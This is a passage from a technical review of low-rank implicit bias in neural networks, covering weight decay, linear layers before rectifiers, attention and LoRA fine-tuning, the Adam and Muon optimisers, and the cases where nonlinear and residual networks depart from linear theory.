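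It is less clear whether low rank causes these gains. The expanded CIFAR-100 network did have lower-rank features and overfitted less. But when Huh and colleagues penalised the effective rank of the original network, accuracy rose by 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, and starting from low-rank weights did no better. A nuclear-norm penalty added 0.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. Expansion also changes the effective step size and the direction of each update, as the earlier sections show, and either change could help a small classifier. Huh and colleagues suggest that a penalty may be a poor substitute for expansion because it keeps changing the weights after the training error has reached zero.

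*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect low-rank weights to help. It bounds the gap between training and test error for networks whose weight matrices have low rank. Up to logarithms, and with other factors held constant, the number of examples needed grows like w r L² for width w, rank r and depth L, compared with w²L² when counting all the parameters. The bound applies to whatever weights training produces, so it does not establish how often training produces low-rank ones.

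### Linear layers before a rectifier

The clearest theory for a nonlinear network concerns linear layers placed in front of a single rectifier layer. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, study

f(x) = aᵀ max(0, W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 x + b) + c,

where the maximum acts on each entry. The linear layers add nothing to the functions the network can represent, but with weight decay they put a Schatten penalty with exponent 2/(L−1) on their product.

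To describe the effect on f itself, Parkinson and colleagues define the index rank, which is the rank of the average gradient outer product, the matrix G of the Neural Feature Ansatz. A function of index rank r varies along only r directions and is constant along all the others. Let R_L(f) be the representation cost divided by L. They prove that

R_L(f) ≤ r^(1−2/L) R_2(f)^(2/L),

together with a lower bound that has the same limit, so R_L(f) approaches r as L grows. A network with few linear layers mostly keeps R_2 small, which favours functions without sharp bends. One with many linear layers mostly reduces the number of directions.

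In their example with three training points in the plane, adding one linear layer is enough to change which function weight decay favors. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ). The function |x_1|/cos φ fits these points and varies along one direction. A sum of two rectifiers, each pointing at one of the two outer points, also fits but varies along both directions. For φ = 20° and no added linear layer, the weight-decay penalty is 2.13 for the first function and 2.00 for the second, so weight decay favors the second. With one added layer, the penalties are about 1.65 and 1.87, so it favors the first.

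Too many layers can push the rank of the learned function below that of the true one. For 32 samples of max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2), which has index rank two, Parkinson and colleagues estimated that the smoothest fit of index rank one has R_2 of 287.5, compared with 2 for the true function. This rank-one fit oscillates wildly between the samples. With L layers, its weight decay penalty falls to 287.5^(2/L), while the true function's stays at 2, so the rank-one fit has the lower penalty from about 17 layers on.

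This did not happen in their experiments. They generated targets with 20 inputs and index rank 1, 2 or 5, added noise of various sizes, and trained networks with weight decay at depths up to nine. They used a validation set to choose the depth and the strength of the decay. Networks with linear layers reached the noise floor with fewer examples than two-layer networks tuned in the same way, and predicted better on inputs from a cube twice as wide as the training cube. Their smaller singular values were often many orders of magnitude lower. With a little noise and a well-chosen depth, the number of singular values above 0.001 almost always equalled the true index rank.

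These targets suit the bias by construction, so the experiments show what linear layers do when the data have few relevant directions, but not how common such data are. The theory also covers only global minimisers of the penalised loss, and the evidence that standard training came close to them is empirical.

### Attention and fine-tuning

Attention layers contain products of matrices as part of their standard design. In each attention head, one product of two trained matrices determines how strongly each word attends to each other word, and a second product determines what information it passes on. Weight decay on two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Kobayashi and colleagues, who showed that weight decay balances these pairs, also found that it considerably lowers the rank of both products in transformers trained with ordinary settings. The rank is already limited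 because the factors are narrow. In the Llama 2 model mentioned earlier, each product is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128, and weight decay reduces the rank further.

Kobayashi and colleagues report that lower rank in the attention layers can make language models worse, and that setting weight decay separately for those layers can help. A user who sets a single weight decay for the whole model may unintentionally penalise their rank.

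Fine-tuning is a more favourable case. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained model's weights and adds to each matrix a trainable product of two thin matrices, whose width r caps the rank of the change. Yaras and colleagues used three factors instead of two. Their analysis of deep factorisation suggests that training changes only a small block of each factor, so they could compress them to nearly the same number of parameters as ordinary LoRA.

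They tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, adapting 72 matrices with r = 8 and training with Adam. On eight language-understanding tasks with 1,024 training examples each, the third factor improved the score by 0.004 to 0.090, with an average of 0.028, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the advantage was largest with 16 examples. With 256 examples, every two-factor update used its full rank of 8. Most three-factor updates had rank between 0 and 4, and the majority were zero to numerical precision, so fine-tuning left those matrices unchanged.

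The theory of deep factorisation predicts these lower ranks, and it is encouraging that they appear in a nonlinear model with a different loss. But the third factor may not fully explain them, because the compressed method also has its own starting weights and a lower learning rate for its outer factors.

### Adam and Muon

Most of the theory concerns gradient descent, but the fine-tuned BERT models and most current language models were trained with Adam. A simplified calculation suggests that Adam could remove the bias. Without its running averages, Adam uses only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. In a diagonal network whose weights all start equal, the two coefficients for the input x = (2, 1) then stay equal, and training toward the target 2 ends at (2/3, 2/3) at every depth. Gradient descent from small weights would end near the sparse solution (1, 0),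 because larger coefficients grow faster under gradient descent.

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, does the same thing to singular values. It replaces each update with approximately the nearest matrix whose singular values are all 1. Suppose again that a problem has one measurement and that the pulls on two singular values are 1 and 0.5. If every layer starts at αI, an exact version of Muon adds the same multiple of the identity to every layer at each step. The two singular values therefore stay equal, and the learned matrix has effective rank 2, however many layers there are. Under gradient descent with four layers, the second singular value would hardly move.

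Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Muon, when training a single-layer classifier, approaches the matrix with the largest margin relative to its largest singular value. This measure of size depends only on the largest singular value, so it does not push training to keep the others small.

Experiments with Adam support the bias toward low rank more than the calculation does. Huh and colleagues found lower effective rank at greater depth with Adam, Shin and Yun found the same in matrix completion, and the three-factor updates of Yaras and colleagues had low rank. These networks mostly started from random matrices that were not diagonal, and Adam's averages make its steps shrink when gradients fluctuate around zero. Adam also treats each entry separately, so its effect on singular values depends on the coordinates, whereas Muon acts on the singular values directly. The idealised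 example therefore gives more reason to doubt the bias under Muon than under Adam, although weight decay penalises the layers under either method and could restore some of the preference for low rank.

### Where nonlinear layers behave differently

Adding rectifier layers does not have the same effect as adding linear ones. When Parkinson and colleagues trained deeper rectifier networks on data from a function that varies along only one direction, the extra layers neither reduced the number of directions along which the network varied nor improved its predictions.

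Part of the explanation is that deep rectifier networks favour a different kind of rank. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) shows that with weight decay and infinite depth, they are biased toward functions of low rank in a nonlinear sense, such as functions that factor through a narrow intermediate layer. By this measure, every function with one output has rank at most one, since its output is a single number. The function max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2) has index rank two but nonlinear rank one, so this bias would not lead extra rectifier layers to simplify it.

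Even the rank of the first layer need not fall. Suppose a network with two hidden rectifier neurons and no constant terms is trained to reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rank-one matrix W_1 = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], with the identity as the second layer, fits exactly because the rectifier sets the negative values to zero. But if gradient flow starts at tiny multiples of these two matrices, each neuron is active on only one example and receives no gradient from the other, so its negative weight never moves. Training ends near W_1 = I, which has rank two. Timor, Vardi and Shamir proved in 2023 that for most datasets of two examples, in their sense of "most", gradient flow on rectifier networks does not minimise the rank even approximately. They also found settings in which sufficiently deep rectifier networks are biased towards low-rank weights.

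Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, weaken the bias as well. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) calculates the minimum-norm weights of a deep linear residual network and finds a bias between minimising the nuclear norm and minimising the rank. Garrod and colleagues suspect that residual connections also help explain why neural collapse is so common, since most of the networks in which researchers first observed it had them.

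Some predictions of the linear theory still hold in nonlinear networks. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) starts from linear convolutional networks, where weight decay puts a Schatten-2/L penalty on each frequency separately. Frequencies that are strong in the training images need only small coefficients to affect the output, so they incur little penalty. The network should therefore become most sensitive to the frequencies that dominate its training data, and more so with greater depth or stronger weight decay.

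They report that nonlinear convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, behaved as predicted. The most informative comparison used a version of CIFAR-10 with low frequencies filtered out, because this changed the data but not the architecture. The linear theory assumes filters as large as the image, while practical networks use filters a few pixels wide, so the agreement extends beyond what the theorem covers. However, the experiments tested which frequencies a network responds to, not whether its weights have low rank.
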